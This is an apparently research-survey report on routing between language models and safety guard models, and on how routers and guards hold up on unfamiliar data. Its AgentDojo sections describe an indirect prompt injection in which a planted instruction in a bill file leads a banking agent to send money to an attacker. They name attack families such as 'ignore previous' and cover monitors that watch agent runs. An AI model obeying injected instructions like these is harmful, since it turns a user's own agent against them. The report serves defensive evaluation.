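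But Lee picked the model for each type of task using the same questions that he then scored, only 42 per type. The figure of 21 therefore makes the table look better than it would on new questions, just as choosing a fixed model in hindsight makes that model look better. The study also measured correct answers, not harm. Across seven scoring rules and three languages, five different models ranked as the best single model, and repeating the whole run with identical settings changed 5.4 percent of the grades. This result applies more directly to baselines, because a deployer who picks a fixed model for its small lead on a test may be following noise.

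### Seven safety datasets

One dataset can't show how common a large selection cost is, so Bhatti and Vaddina wrote down a rule for choosing others before calculating any costs. The rule required at least five models scored on the same items and at least four groups to hold out. Six datasets qualified, including two added after an independent verifier noticed that the first search had missed them. They registered a seventh, AIR-Bench 2024, separately before downloading its scores. The groups are attack methods in HarmBench and categories or domains of harm in the other datasets.

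| Dataset | Models × items | Groups | Cost, groups held out | Cost, random split | 95% interval for the difference | Permutation p | Cost as share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, main set | 44 × 393 | 7 | 0.0454 | 0.0026 | 0.0329 to 0.0491 | 0.005 | 57% |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 × 44 | 4 | 0.0076 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 to 0.0098 | 0.005 | 40% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 × 5,694 | 16 | 0.0053 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 to 0.0055 | 0.005 | 12% |
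| HarmBench | 19 × 2,210 | 16 | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | −0.0002 to 0.0023 | 0.005 | 3% |
| HELM Safety, XSTest | 44 × 200 | 8 | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | −0.0013 to 0.0035 | 0.010 | 52% |
| HELM Safety, SimpleSafetyTests | 44 × 99 | 5 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | −0.0041 to 0.0047 | 0.343 | 60% |
| XSTest, human labels | 5 × 200 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | −0.0027 to 0.0008 | 0.930 | 17% |

All differences between the two splits are for pools of two models. A dataset passes the registered test if the interval for this difference lies entirely above zero, and the top three datasets pass. Bhatti and Vaddina later added a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels 200 times to check whether holding out real groups produces a larger difference than holding out arbitrary groups of the same sizes. HarmBench also passes this test. The XSTest part of HELM Safety comes close to passing, but its result changes with the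 random draw of pairs.

The last column shows the hindsight baseline's gain over the training-chosen baseline as a share of headroom, which here is the most a perfect router could gain over the training-chosen baseline. On the main HELM set the share is 57 percent, so a real router would have to capture more than half of the possible gain just to tie with the hindsight baseline. On HarmBench, 3 percent would be enough. The shares in the bottom three rows mean little, because a perfect router could gain at most about one point there. Between 16 and 40 percent of the models in those datasets never gave a harmful answer, so a better choice of model can improve little. The SORRY-Bench share is probably too high, because each of its items averages ten prompts, which understates what a perfect router could gain.

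The direction of the effect is fairly general, but its size isn't. The effect on the main HELM set is six times the next largest. The seven rows also amount to fewer than seven independent tests, because the datasets overlap. HarmBench shares prompts with the main HELM set, the three HELM rows use the same 44 models, and AIR-Bench includes 40 of those models.

The researchers also could not predict where the selection loss would be high. They expected it to rise when the ranking of models varied more between groups, but found no relation (a correlation of −0.03). On HarmBench, for example, another model is safer than the overall safest model under 14 of the 16 attack methods, yet the selection loss is tiny. For AIR-Bench, they predicted a loss of at least 0.02 and measured 0.0053.

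### AgentDojo and LLMRouterBench

Bhatti and Vaddina also re-scored AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks with tools while an attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. Its tasks are grouped into suites, each set in one simulated environment, so shifts of several sizes can be compared. The grid has 28 configurations (each a model with or without a defence) and 478 scenarios. For pools of two, three and five, the selection cost is 0.003 to 0.004 with random splits, 0.004 to 0.008 with user tasks held out, and 0.027 to 0.028 with whole suites held out. For the full pool, the corresponding figures are 0.002, 0.015 and 0.017.

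The router's performance penalty grows as the test data move further from the training data, and holding out suites makes it seven to nine times as large in the small pools. But the grid contains only three suites and one family of attacks, so this factor could easily differ elsewhere. When only the user tasks are new, the router does slightly better than even the hindsight baseline in pools of two and three. Any router also has little to gain on AgentDojo, because one configuration is already nearly free of harm.

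*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly 400,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets and uses them to compare ten routing methods. One pool has 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, tested on 15 datasets for accuracy alone. The other has 13 flagship models, tested on 10 datasets for accuracy and price. The hindsight baseline that prompted this inquiry, called Best Single, is the model with the highest average accuracy over all datasets.

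Routing looks weak by this measure. With the small models, the leading methods are almost equally accurate, and close to a lookup that assigns each dataset its best model. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the gain may come from recognising broad subjects such as mathematics or code. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) similarly reports that routers often send most questions from each data source to one model, regardless of difficulty. With the flagship models, the best method is 4 percent more accurate than Best Single, several others are no more accurate than Best Single, and the commercial service OpenRouter is 24.7 percent less accurate, although it uses its own pool of models.

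Hindsight apparently doesn't explain these disappointing results for the small models. Bhatti and Vaddina rebuilt the comparison from the released answers of 20 models on 18 datasets. With the full pool, choosing Best Single on training data instead of test data doesn't lower its score, whether the split is random or holds out a dataset. They didn't run the same check on the 13 flagship models.

Best Single is chosen by its average over many datasets, so leaving one out rarely changes the winner. Holding out a dataset matters more when the evaluator picks the best model for each dataset separately. In pools of two, the accuracy lost in selection then rises from 0.32 points with a random split to 2.58 points with the dataset held out. In the full pool, it rises only from 2.16 to 3.10 points. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted at least a fivefold increase and found it in pools of two and three,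 but not in pools of five or twenty. A hindsight baseline is therefore fairly safe when one model leads on a broad average, but much less so when the test covers a single new subject.

### What the HELM result depends on

The largest uncertainty in the main result comes from the judging. An answer counts as harmful if either the GPT judge or the Llama judge labels it harmful, and the two agree on only 82.8 percent of answers. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the held-out comparison with each judge alone.

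| Pool size k | Selection cost, either judge | GPT judge alone | Llama judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| 44 | 0.113 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

In pools of up to five models, the penalty is higher with categories held out than with a random split under either judge. In the full pool, it falls from 0.113 with the combined labels to 0.012 with the GPT judge's labels alone, and is zero in three of the five test rounds. The router's average advantage over the training-chosen baseline, 0.031 with the combined labels, also disappears. The figures for small pools are therefore more reliable. The router collapses onto one model whichever judge supplies the labels.

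Copyright, which accounts for 100 of the 393 prompts, also has a large influence. Without it, the gap between the held-out and random-split results for pairs shrinks by about three quarters, from 0.041 to 0.011. Requests to reproduce protected text differ from requests for dangerous instructions, so a model's record on the other six categories may be a poor guide to how it handles copyright. This is a real example of deployment traffic differing from the test prompts, but its large influence makes the average a bad forecast for other new categories.

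Which categories share a test round also affects the penalty. Over 200 random arrangements, the penalty for pairs averages 0.037, with a 95 percent range of 0.026 to 0.045. The headline figure comes from an arrangement near the top of that range, but even the low end is ten times the random-split penalty.

The routers are simple, and a better one might keep more of its skill on new categories. Accuracy comparisons give some reason to doubt this. In one from *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a dozen routers of different designs all score between 0.80 and 0.82. But designs with similar benchmark accuracy could still differ in how well they avoid harm on unfamiliar requests.

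The comparison also doesn't account for how often a cautious fixed model refuses harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models does so at 1.62 times the median rate. A router that did slightly more harm but refused far fewer harmless requests could be the better product.

All of these safety results come from one preprint by Bhatti and Vaddina, two researchers at Quantiphi Analytics. They recorded their predictions in their own log, without an independent time stamp, and provide the code and result files only on request. The underlying datasets are public, so other researchers can repeat the HELM comparison from scratch. No one can do the same for other groups' safety routers using the evaluations Bhatti and Vaddina found, because those don't include results for individual requests. The available evidence on how those routers handle unfamiliar data comes from their developers' own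 tests.

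## Tests of routers on datasets they were not trained on

A developer can train a router on one dataset and test it on others that different people collected. This is a held-out-group split in which the groups are whole datasets, so the topics, writing style and share of harmful requests can all change at once. Tests of guard routers measure how well a system labels text as safe or unsafe, not how often harmful output reaches users, which also depends on how the answering model handles the requests a guard lets through. Tests of routers built to save money mostly measure whether answers are correct.

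### SafeRoute on four unfamiliar datasets

SafeRoute's small guard is Llama-Guard-3-1B, and its large guard is Llama-Guard-3-8B. Lee and colleagues train the router on the training part of WildGuardMix, using the oracle's choices as labels. An example is labeled 1, or hard, if only the large guard classifies it correctly, and 0 otherwise. In one hard example, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman* and gets an answer about the game. The small guard classifies this as harmful, while the large guard correctly classifies it as safe.

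The label 0 covers cases where both guards are right, both are wrong, or only the small one is right. In the last case, calling the large guard introduces an error. This happens often enough that sending every doubtful case to the large guard is not necessarily the cautious choice. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard has a safety F1 of 0.670 and the large guard 0.705, while the oracle reaches 0.810.

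The router's input is the small guard's internal state after the last word of the text. When Lee and colleagues used features from a separate text encoder instead, the router overfitted badly. Because few examples are hard, they also added seven paraphrases of each training example, which improved the router's average score across the test datasets.

The router's score is its routing F1, which treats "hard" as the class to find. About 86 of the 1,689 test examples in WildGuardMix are hard. A router that found 47 of these and wrongly sent 39 others to the large guard would have a routing F1 of about 0.55, close to SafeRoute's actual 0.543. Sending a random half of the examples to the large guard would give about 0.09.

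The main alternative is an entropy rule, which calls the large guard whenever the small guard's prediction is uncertain. At the threshold used here, that means a predicted probability of harm between about 11 and 89 percent. Lee and colleagues also repeated the experiment with IBM's Granite-Guardian-3-8B as the large guard.

| Dataset | Text judged | Harmful share | SafeRoute, Llama 8B | Entropy rule, Llama 8B | SafeRoute, Granite 8B | Entropy rule, Granite 8B |
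|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (source) | prompt and response | 17% | 0.543 | 0.295 | 0.614 | 0.318 |
| WildGuardMix prompts (source) | prompt | 44% | 0.505 | 0.311 | 0.613 | 0.406 |
| ToxicChat | prompt | 7% | 0.568 | 0.400 | 0.489 | 0.390 |
| HarmBench | prompt and response | 45% | 0.512 | 0.409 | 0.559 | 0.435 |
| XSTest | prompt and response | 17% | 0.499 | 0.247 | 0.562 | 0.278 |
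| OpenAI Moderation | prompt | 31% | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.326 | 0.364 |

With the Llama guards, SafeRoute's score holds up fairly well on three of the four unfamiliar datasets, and on ToxicChat it is higher than on the source data. With Granite as the large guard, all four scores are below the source scores, and ToxicChat is more than 12 points lower. The same router design, trained on the same data, may therefore transfer less well for one pair of guards than for another.

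SafeRoute's clear failure is on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where it does worse than the entropy rule with either large guard. The difference is well outside the variation between SafeRoute's five training runs. The entropy rule doesn't learn from WildGuardMix which examples are hard, so it depends less on new data resembling that dataset. But it also doesn't account for when the large guard is right, which probably explains why it does worse than SafeRoute on the other datasets.

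Comparisons down a column are less reliable than comparisons within a row because routing F1 depends on the share of examples that are hard, which differs between datasets. A filter's F1 depends on prevalence in the same way. Routing F1 also doesn't distinguish between a missed threat and a false alarm. In the *Hitman* example, a routing error would only block a harmless exchange.

Lee and colleagues report the complete system's safety F1 in graphs, not numbers. They report that SafeRoute with the Llama guards clearly improves on the small guard and performs about as well as the large one, with less delay. But with Granite, SafeRoute gains slightly less safety F1 than the entropy rule on HarmBench, even though its routing F1 is much higher (0.559 against 0.435). The entropy rule calls the large guard more often, and some of the extra calls correct a wrong verdict. The unnecessary calls lower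 its routing F1, but their main effect on the system is added delay.

The need for the large guard also depends on the type of attack. On HarmBench, both SafeRoute and the oracle call it most often for persuasion-based attacks and least often for a well-known older method that was probably in the small guard's training data.

### RouteGuard with two sources held out

RouteGuard has five specialist guards, which cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned each of them from Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small guard model from Alibaba. The router is another Qwen3Guard model, which outputs the names of the specialists to run, or an empty list if it classifies the conversation as harmless. In RouteGuard-8B, the router has 8 billion parameters and the specialists still have 0.6 billion. The system labels a conversation unsafe if any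 selected specialist detects a violation. If the router classifies a harmful request as harmless, no specialist checks the conversation, so none can correct the error.

Mo and colleagues tested the system on GuardZoo, their collection of relabeled samples from nine datasets. They trained on 80 percent of the samples from seven of the datasets and used the remaining 20 percent for the ordinary test. They kept the other two datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation (6,663 samples in total), out of training and used them for a second test. They labeled all nine datasets with the same procedure, so "unsafe" means the same thing in both tests.

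| System | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources | Unsafe F1, familiar sources | Unsafe F1, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 66.3 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 89.2 | 86.8 | 91.5 | 66.1 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.2 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 81.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
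| Graph router, same specialists | 80.1 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 54.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour router, same specialists | 71.3 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 29.5 |

RouteGuard-8B loses 25 points of F1 on the held-out sources but only 2 points of accuracy. The nearest-neighbour router, which copies its decisions from similar training examples, becomes more accurate while its F1 falls by 42 points. F1 can fall this much without a similar drop in accuracy because harmful samples are much rarer in the held-out sources.

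The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much rarer. Let e be the share of all samples that a system gets wrong, and c the share that it correctly flags as unsafe. Then

F1 = 2c / (2c + e), and so c = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For RouteGuard-8B on the held-out sources, e is 0.129 and c is 0.127. The true share of unsafe samples must lie between c and c + e, because the system caught a share c and missed at most e. Together, the limits for all the tested systems put the unsafe share at 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 58 to 60 percent in the familiar sources. A guard that labeled every sample safe would therefore be 76 to 85 percent accurate on the held-out sources without catching any unsafe samples.

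The drop in prevalence alone could account for RouteGuard's lower F1. With the error rates it had on the familiar sources, its F1 on the held-out ones would have been between 59 and 74. But by the same calculation, RouteGuard-8B missed at most about 5 percent of unsafe samples from familiar sources and between 17 and 47 percent from held-out ones. It also wrongly flagged fewer harmless samples, with a rate of 20 to 26 percent on familiar sources and 2 to 12 percent on held-out ones. Neither the accuracy nor the F1 figure shows the extra misses, which an operator would want to know about.

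Mo and colleagues suggest that separating routing from specialist judgment can make a guard system more robust. The comparison with Qwen3Guard-8B, a single guard from the same model family as RouteGuard, supports this because its F1 falls to 36.9. The comparison with Llama-Guard-3-8B does not support it, because that single guard, fine-tuned on the same data, has an F1 of 66.1 on the held-out sources, practically the same as RouteGuard's. Per thousand held-out samples, Llama-Guard-3-8B catches about 21 more unsafe ones than RouteGuard-8B and wrongly flags about 45 more harmless ones. An operator who worries mainly about missed harm might reasonably prefer the single guard.

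The specialists don't provide the robustness by themselves either. The four other routers that Mo and colleagues tested use the same five specialists, and their held-out F1 ranges from 29.5 to 54.1. RouteGuard differs from them in using a large, fine-tuned guard model as its router.

Fine-tuning may also have damaged Qwen3Guard-8B, which would make it a poor stand-in for single guards in general. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 74.7 on ToxicChat and 78.8 on OpenAI Moderation for the much smaller Qwen3Guard-0.6B without further training. The scores are not directly comparable because Mo and colleagues relabeled both datasets, but a gap of almost 40 points in the smaller model's favor is hard to attribute to labels alone.

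RouteGuard-8B is better than Llama-Guard-3-8B at identifying the category of harm on the held-out sources, with an F1 score, pooled across all fifteen categories, of 53.0 compared with 46.4. That could matter to an operator who blocks some categories and only logs others. But the published scores have no error bars, and Mo and colleagues point out that two held-out English-language chat and moderation sources cannot represent new languages, media or threats.

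### Public prompts and newly written ones

Even if a dataset is held out, a guard's developer may have trained the guard on the same public data. Writing new prompts is one way to avoid this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. It tested the guards individually, without a router, but a guard router can only choose among verdicts like these.

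His comparison covers nine of the ten guards, and all nine are less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points. Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts, because harmless prompts make up 38 percent of the public set and only 7 percent of the new one. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it loses accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. The last column of the table removes this effect by comparing only harmful prompts. Its ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set, and a negative number means the guard did better on the new prompts.

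| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts (%) | Accuracy, new prompts (%) | Fall (points) | Fall on harmful prompts only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
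| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 26 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 38 to 47 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The 26-point fall for Llama-Guard-3-8B comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since the model catches only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and roughly the same share of the new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B is worse at detecting the new harmful prompts, catching between 29 and 36 percent of them compared with about 90 percent of the public ones.

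Young argues that evaluators should judge guards primarily by how well they generalise. Accuracy on new prompts, together with the false-alarm rate, is a more useful guide than the size of the fall in accuracy on those prompts. A weak guard can have a small fall, since a guard that guessed at random would have none. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest fall but blocks about a third of harmless prompts.

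The ranking of the guards also changes. An operator who chose the most accurate guard on the public prompts would install Qwen3Guard-8B. On the new prompts, the most accurate guard is Llama-Guard-3-1B, which scores 17 points higher than Qwen3Guard-8B. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the same kind of selection loss for answering models, but in points of harm instead of accuracy.

Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, so the order of the three best guards on them could easily be due to chance. He also wrote the prompts himself, in styles he expected to get past guards, and real users would produce a different mix. Some labels are debatable. One of his edge cases asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a guard apparently fails if it lets such a question through.

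The measurements also call for caution. The prompt counts Young lists for the individual sources add up to 1,545, not 1,445. In a separate experiment, changing only the instruction template around each prompt moved ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy by 20.7 points but Qwen3Guard-8B's by only 1 point, so the template probably doesn't explain the fall for Qwen3Guard-8B. Young suspects that some guards saw the public prompts in training, but notes that his data can't rule out an ordinary difference between the two sets as the explanation.

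Two of the guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also sometimes answered a request instead of classifying it, in 13.6 and 11.1 percent of their responses respectively. A test of safe and unsafe labels can miss this failure. A router that relies on a guard's label needs a rule for handling responses without one.

### From chat messages to agent traces

Requests can also arrive in a format that a guard was not trained on. Most guards are trained on single prompts and responses, while an AI agent produces a long record of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A harmful step may be in the middle of that record. Pham and colleagues tested chat-trained guards on ATBench, a benchmark of such agent traces, and on two benchmarks that require the guard to apply a written policy.

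| Guard model | Trained mainly for | F1, ATBench | F1, PolicyGuardBench | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG-4B | agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | written policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | several forms | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
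| GPT-5.2 | general use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Qwen3Guard-0.6B has an F1 of 85.2 on ordinary prompts from WildGuardMix but 9.8 on agent traces, where a larger model in the same family does no better. This drop is much larger than any in the RouteGuard test, where the training data and the held-out sources both had familiar formats. An operator who adds tools to a chatbot and keeps the old guard could lose most of the guard's protection even if users' requests stay the same.

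The guards' confidence also becomes unreliable. Pham and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by the guard's confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. For Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the error is 6 points on WildGuardMix prompts and 49 points on ATBench. A guard with 95 percent confidence in its verdicts would have a 49-point error if 46 percent of them were right. This undermines routers like the entropy rule, which call a stronger guard only when the first one's confidence is low, because they don't pass on wrong verdicts made with high confidence.

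UniGuard is an attempt to fix both problems through training. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, agent traces and records of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-0.6B to give every version of a case the same verdict and a similar internal representation. Training also penalizes the guard for being more confident about one version than its performance on the others justifies.

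The resulting guard reaches an F1 of 66.4 on ATBench, with a calibration error of 8 points, and loses only about a third of a point on average on ordinary prompts and responses. Removing the part of the training that aligns the different versions lowers F1 on ATBench to 42.6. Removing the confidence penalty leaves F1 almost unchanged at 66.0 but raises the calibration error to 26 points. If the guard passes low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model, it decides 73 percent of ATBench cases itself with the penalty and 34 percent without it, though its verdicts on the 34 percent are more accurate.

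Whether an F1 of 66 is good depends on the share of traces that are unsafe. On a benchmark where half are unsafe, a guard that flagged every trace would score 67. UniGuard's training data also included agent traces, so ATBench tests it on an unfamiliar format but a familiar kind of input. Pham and colleagues limit their claim to changes of form, excluding new tools and new subjects, and caution that their synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones.

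The table also supports guard routing. AgentDoG does best on agent traces and PolicyGuard on its own policy benchmark, but PolicyGuard is nearly useless on ATBench. Agent traces look nothing like chat messages, so a simple rule could probably select the right specialist from the form of the input. This is easier than SafeRoute's task of predicting which of two similar guards will make a mistake. It would still be unclear how well each specialist handles unfamiliar subjects within its own type of input.

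### Routers built for cost and quality

Developers have also used datasets outside the training data to test routers that choose which model answers a prompt, but these tests usually measure whether the answers are correct. They can show whether a router's predictions remain accurate on new subjects, but not whether the router would avoid harmful answers.

*LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that feeds each request to an open-weight model and reads that model's internal state just before it would start to write an answer. A small neural network then uses that state to estimate how likely each candidate model is to answer correctly. The open-weight model need not be one of the candidates, so the method also works for closed models such as GPT-5.4.

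Varshney and colleagues run two distribution-shift tests on a router that chooses among nine models, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to small open ones. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark; LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. In the milder test, they train the router on 4,722 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and test it on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. In the harder test, they remove all HLE questions from training and test the router on 1,225 of them. In both tests, they compare the router with a version trained on the full mixture.

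| Router | Loss on new subjects (points) | HLE accuracy, HLE in training (%) | HLE accuracy, HLE left out (%) | Loss on HLE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state router | 0.74 | 44.3 | 32.9 | 11.43 |
| Separate predictor per model | 0.40 | 39.0 | 12.8 | 26.20 |
| Shared predictor for all models | 1.26 | 42.9 | 30.9 | 12.08 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 29.8 | 23.4 | 6.37 |
| Graph router | 5.68 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 17.06 |

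The router loses 0.74 points when the subjects change and 11.43 points when the hardest benchmark is missing from its training data. Two other routers in Varshney and colleagues' comparison lose less than 0.74 points, although they call that loss the smallest of all the routers. The full mixture contains more than twice as many training questions, so some of the 0.74-point loss may come from having less data.

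A router may lose little accuracy on new subjects even if it chooses models poorly. Every router in the test scores between 82 and 91 percent on the humanities questions, which suggests that many of the candidate models can answer most of them. When several models would answer a question correctly, the router can pick any of them without losing accuracy. The choice matters more on HLE, because most of the models fail on most of its questions. The separate predictors lose only 0.40 points on the humanities questions but 26.20 on HLE, so a router can do well when the subject changes and still fail badly when the difficulty changes.

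When HLE is left out of training, the internal-state router's predictions for HLE questions have an average AUROC of 0.637, while those of the other routers are between 0.541 and 0.554, not far above chance. A model's internal state therefore seems to preserve some information that the text features lose. But 0.637 is close to the 0.651 that Bhatti and Vaddina found when using simple word counts to predict harm on unseen categories, so even this more elaborate signal becomes weak on unfamiliar requests.

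The two shift tests compare each router only with itself, so they don't show whether it would beat the fixed model chosen on the training data. On a random split of the same pool, the internal-state router is only 1.2 points more accurate than the best fixed model, so it has only a small lead to lose under a shift.

*Universal Model Routing* (2025) also tests a router on a dataset it was not trained on. It trains the router on prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and tests it on benchmark questions from EmbedLLM. This shift from live conversation to benchmark questions is useful, but the paper again measures accuracy at a given cost, and an operator worried about harm needs a test of the opposite shift, from test prompts to live conversation.

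The DSC benchmark, presented at EACL 2026, comes closer to testing safety because it includes harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The routers sent most of these requests to the weaker of their two models. Training a router to save money doesn't lead it to treat harmful requests as difficult, since many are short and plainly worded. Whether this leads to more harm depends on how often the weaker model complies, which can't be determined from the router's choices alone. People can also word requests to influence which model a router picks, so an operator can't assume that harmful requests will be split among the models as they were in the test.

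## Agents that meet the attack after the router has decided

In most of the tests described so far, the router could read the content that made a request dangerous. But an AI agent can receive a harmless request and encounter dangerous content several steps later, in an email, web page or file returned by one of its tools. By then, the router has usually chosen the model. An instruction that an attacker plants in such material is called an indirect prompt injection.

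### A bill with an instruction inside it

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the agent benchmark that Bhatti and Vaddina re-scored, tests this situation by pairing ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals. In the simulated bank, for example, one user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file from December 2023, and one attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

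A router in front of this agent receives only the sentence about the bill. It might pick the cheaper of two models because paying a bill is routine. The model then calls a tool to open the file. Suppose the file contains both the bill and a message from the attacker telling the agent to transfer money first. The model either ignores the message and pays the bill, or it transfers the money. AgentDojo's code checks the bank's resulting state to determine whether the attacker succeeded, so the benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge, which the injected text might also mislead.

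Debenedetti and colleagues combine each of the bank's 16 user tasks with each of 9 attackers' goals to get 144 test cases. Nine of these cases and the version without an attack start with the same sentence about the bill, so a router that reads only the request has to give all ten the same risk estimate.

The request still carries some information because it suggests which tools and documents the agent will use. Bhatti and Vaddina found that a predictor using one set of text features from the prompt alone has an AUROC of 0.647 on AgentDojo. Other features might do better. For one configuration that ran against every attack family, the harm rate varied almost as much between user tasks (standard deviation 0.126) as between attack families (0.151).

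### What a perfect early choice is worth

The oracle router here chooses among complete recorded runs, so its result is the best that any early choice could achieve. Across 28 configurations and 478 scenarios, the oracle let no attacks succeed, and the safest single configuration, picked in hindsight and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, let one succeed. The baseline chosen on training data has a harm rate of 0.0149, so a perfect router could lower that rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

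Bhatti and Vaddina also looked at single attack families, using fewer configurations but 949 scenarios for each family.

| Attack family | Configurations | Harm rate, hindsight baseline | Harm rate, oracle | Headroom (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important instructions | 5 | 2.11% | 0.53% | 1.58 |
| Direct | 4 | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.53 |
| Ignore previous | 4 | 1.37% | 0.95% | 0.42 |

The headroom for the first family is 1.80 points over the baseline chosen on training data. A perfect router that commits before the run would therefore reduce harm by at most one to two points on these data. The true limit is probably lower, because the oracle selects among single recorded runs, so its score includes gains due to luck.

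Their trained router gained none of this. On the first family, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.884, but in each of the five test rounds the tuned router sent every request to a single configuration, usually the baseline chosen during training. The AUROC is also less reliable than the 949 scenarios suggest, because they contain only 99 distinct inputs.

Adding a defence changed the harm rate much more than routing could. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence lowered it from 47.7 to 6.8 percent on the same family of attacks. Operators should therefore treat each combination of model and defence as a separate candidate. They also need to compare candidates on the same attacks. When Bhatti and Vaddina matched the attacks, every defence lowered harm. In the pooled data, one defence appears to raise harm only because the defended runs faced one attack family and the undefended runs faced all fifteen.

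### Why AgentDojo can't settle the matter

The small headroom on AgentDojo doesn't show how much routing would help in a pool where each model resists attacks that the others fall for. Bhatti and Vaddina tried to create such a pool by removing the dominant configurations, which raised the headroom to 5.0 points. A router then did 2.9 points less harm on average than the baseline chosen on training data, but it beat that baseline in only three of five test rounds, and its completion rate for user tasks was 6.5 points lower. They had also picked the configurations to remove based on their harm on the same data, so they don't count this result as evidence for routing.

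An agent's low harm rate can also reflect a lack of skill. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they attempt it. A router that considers only harm may therefore favor a less capable agent.

The larger problem is missing data. The released AgentDojo results cover 7,735 scenarios in 15 attack families, but 12 of the families were tested on only one configuration. A fair comparison can use only the scenarios that were run on every configuration. There are 478 of these, all from the "important instructions" family, in which the injected message tells the agent to complete the attacker's task before the user's. They therefore can't show how a router performs on a new family of attacks, which is the shift an operator would worry about most.

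More complete grids are feasible. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo suites. A similar grid that also covered many attack families would allow a much better test of routing.

### Watching for the attack during the run

A monitor that reads the agent's record during the run has access to injected text as soon as it arrives. Bhatti and Vaddina used 872 runs from five models to train a classifier that predicts from the record so far whether a run will end in harm.

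The first version of the researchers' classifier scored misleadingly well. Its AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.803 once the record included the agent's first message, before any attack was visible. The classifier had learned to recognise which model was writing, and the models' harm rates ranged from 1 to 56 percent. The length of the record also predicted harm, because injections that arrived early led to harm in 28.7 percent of runs and those that arrived at the tenth step or later almost never did. The researchers therefore calculated AUROC within each model and compared runs in which the injection arrived at the same step.

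| Point in the run | AUROC, new user tasks | AUROC, new user tasks and new attack families |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injected text appears | 0.722 | 0.705 |
| When it appears | 0.808 | 0.703 |

Reading the injected text helped the monitor when it had seen the attack family in training, but made no measurable difference when the family was new. The monitor had probably learned the wording of particular attacks, much as the HELM Safety router had learned the categories of request. An AUROC of about 0.70 is still useful, but it seems to come from clues that were available before the attack arrived. The prompt-only predictor's 0.647 comes from a different set of runs, so the gap between it and the monitor's scores doesn't measure how much watching the run adds.

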